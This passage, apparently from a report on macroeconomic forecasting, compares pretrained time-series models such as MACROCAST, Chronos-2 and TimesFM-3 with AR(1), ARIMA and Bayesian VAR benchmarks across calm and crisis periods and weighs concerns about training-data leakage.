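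Gains for some series were far above the median. For payroll employment, MACROCAST's RMSFE was 25% below the AR(1)'s at one month and 10% below at twelve. Chronos-2 did best on housing starts and permits, where its typical gain grew from 12% at one month to 24% at a year. Carriero and colleagues note that this lead could partly reflect Chronos-2's larger training data, so the first leak may have contributed. For industrial production, no method was much better than the AR(1) beyond one month, and for the stock market, none was reliably better at any horizon.

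#### Calm and turbulent years

Carriero and colleagues also compared the accuracy of MACROCAST and the AR(1) over time for five prominent series, using the RMSFE over the previous twelve months. For employment, unemployment and the federal funds rate, MACROCAST outperformed the AR(1) most around the 2001 recession and especially in 2008–09. In the mid-2000s and in 2016–19, the AR(1) was hard to beat, and for several series it was more accurate. For industrial production and capacity utilization, the two methods were about equally accurate throughout.

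This is the clearest evidence on how pretrained models perform in calm and turbulent years, and it agrees with the results for factor models. It consists of charts for five series, with no average ratios for calm years alone. MACROCAST had no access to later data, so its lead in 2008–09 cannot be due to memorized outcomes.

MACROCAST did not always win in turbulent periods. It clearly lost on the federal funds rate in 2022–23, when the Federal Reserve raised rates month after month and a forecast of further increases was hard to beat. It also trailed on unemployment in 2022–24, as the labour market slowly cooled.

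### How demanding is an AR(1)?

An AR(1) uses one past value, and for some series that is too little. The MACROCAST test shows this best for prices, which enter the data as the *change* in monthly inflation. If inflation is a trend plus noise, its change follows Δπₜ = aₜ − θaₜ₋₁, and a forecaster needs many past values to predict it well. The best possible MSFE one period ahead is the variance of a. An AR(1) with the best possible coefficient has an MSFE that is larger by the factor

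1 + θ⁴ / (1 + θ²)

The next table shows how much a forecast that puts the right weights on the series' own past values could improve on an AR(1). The θ values are Stock and Watson's estimates for quarterly US inflation.

| θ | Period it roughly describes | Best univariate RMSFE relative to an AR(1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1970s | 0.998 |
| 0.65 | 1984–2004 on average | 0.943 |
| 0.85 | Early 2000s | 0.876 |

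In the 1970s an AR(1) would have been nearly optimal, but by the early 2000s a better weighting of past inflation alone would have cut its RMSFE by 12%. MACROCAST's median gain for prices one month ahead was 4%. Monthly inflation may have a different θ from quarterly inflation, but a gain of this size could easily come from using the series' own past better, so it is weak evidence that pretraining or other series helped.

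In this model, the best forecast of the change in inflation at longer horizons is zero, so no method can improve on it. MACROCAST's ratio for prices is about 0.998 from three months on. This ratio does not show how well MACROCAST would forecast inflation over the coming year, which matters more to a central bank.

The same doubt applies to other series. Monthly payroll growth is noisy, so an average of several recent months probably forecasts it better than the latest month does. Carriero and colleagues suggest that the AR(1) describes housing poorly at longer horizons. Their test leaves out autoregressions with more past values, trend-plus-noise models and averages of simple methods. Beating an AR(1) in 80% of cases is therefore a lower standard than beating the best simple forecast.

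### A test on data the models could not have seen

Ebrahim and colleagues used tougher benchmarks for TimesFM-3. The main benchmark was automatic ARIMA, which chooses for each series how many past values and past forecast errors to use and whether to forecast changes instead of levels. It can therefore select either an ordinary autoregression or the trend-plus-noise form. They also used an average of three classical methods.

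To rule out memorization, they forecast data published after TimesFM-3's documented training data ended. They took 101 monthly US series, gave every method the 240 months to December 2024 and forecast January 2025 to June 2026. They scored the forecasts by mean absolute error divided by a naive rule's error on the earlier data, so lower is better.

| | Mean score over the 101 series |
|---|---|
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.540 |
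| Average of three classical methods | 0.556 |
| TiRex (pretrained) | 0.556 |
| TimesFM-3 (pretrained) | 0.607 |

TimesFM-3 was significantly better than only one other method, a rule that repeats the value from the same month a year earlier. It did not differ significantly from automatic ARIMA, and for the median series the two were close, at 0.426 for TimesFM-3 and 0.411 for automatic ARIMA. A few large misses raised TimesFM-3's average error. It had forecast that the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates would continue much further than they did.

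Chronos-2 and TiRex came out during the test period, so the researchers repeated the comparison from November 2025 onwards. Automatic ARIMA still had the lowest score, 0.722, and TimesFM-3, at 0.857, beat only the naive methods.

The test is small. All the forecasts start from the same month, so one surprise can affect many series. The researchers do not divide the 18 months into calm and turbulent ones, but inflation forecasts, at least, had small errors in 2025. From the earlier evidence on quiet years, we would expect a tie between TimesFM-3 and classical methods.

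Ebrahim and colleagues also simulated 7,200 series from nine known processes. TimesFM-3's error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method, whereas every classical method's error was at least 2.2 times the best in at least one situation. The worst classical failures came when a method had only two years of monthly data to learn a seasonal pattern. Without those cases, automatic ARIMA's worst ratio was 1.62. A pretrained model may therefore be a safe choice for someone with hundreds of short and varied series, but the main US macroeconomic series have decades of data.

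### Do pretrained models gain most in crises?

*Macroeconomics with Foundation Models* (2026), by Pablo Guerron-Quintana and two colleagues, makes the most direct claim that pretrained models change the answer. As Carriero and colleagues summarize the study, Chronos-2 forecast small, medium and large sets of US series better on average than a Bayesian VAR, with its largest lead in crises. Further training on the short macroeconomic record made Chronos-2 worse in most cases, apparently because it learned the quirks of that sample and lost some of its general knowledge. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (2024), by Carriero and colleagues, also found little benefit from such training.

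The crisis result is plausible, but two things weaken it. The benchmark was a Bayesian VAR, which did worse than an AR(1) at most horizons in the MACROCAST test, so beating it does not necessarily mean beating a simple forecast. Chronos-2 dates from October 2025, after all the crises, and Carriero and colleagues list the study among those that do not remove both leaks. Their summary gives no figure for calm years. Guerron-Quintana works with the Amazon team that built Chronos-2.

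That team's own paper, *Chronos-2* (2026), tests the model on the components of German consumer prices for 2021–25. When the model forecast each component from its own past, it was about as accurate as automatic ARIMA and similar methods. It became significantly more accurate when it could also use the related components, which is also how a successful factor model gains accuracy. The reported comparison covers the whole period, including both the surge and the fall in inflation.

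Evidence from New Zealand is more favourable to pretrained models in calm years. Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025), in *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models*, tested Chronos, Moirai and TimeGPT on GDP growth and three broad sectors, using data from 1999 to 2024. They compared the models with the last observed value, an ARIMA model, and the New Zealand central bank's factor and machine learning models. They conclude that pretrained models can match or beat classical ones in both stable and volatile conditions. The pretrained models also lost accuracy in sudden shocks, though they recovered faster. But the study forecast GDP growth over a whole year, so the figures for consecutive quarters overlap heavily, and the models may have seen these published series in training.

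In March 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, introduced BISTRO, a version of Salesforce's Moirai trained further on the bank's large collection of macroeconomic data. *Introducing BISTRO* (Koyuncu, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports reliable forecasts for the main economic aggregates. Carriero and colleagues credit the model with correctly forecasting that the 2021 rise in inflation would last, which most professional forecasters missed. This would be an achievement if the model had no information about the outcome, but Carriero and colleagues do not count BISTRO among the models free of both leaks. A correct forecast in a turbulent year is also not evidence of how well the model forecasts in a stable economy.
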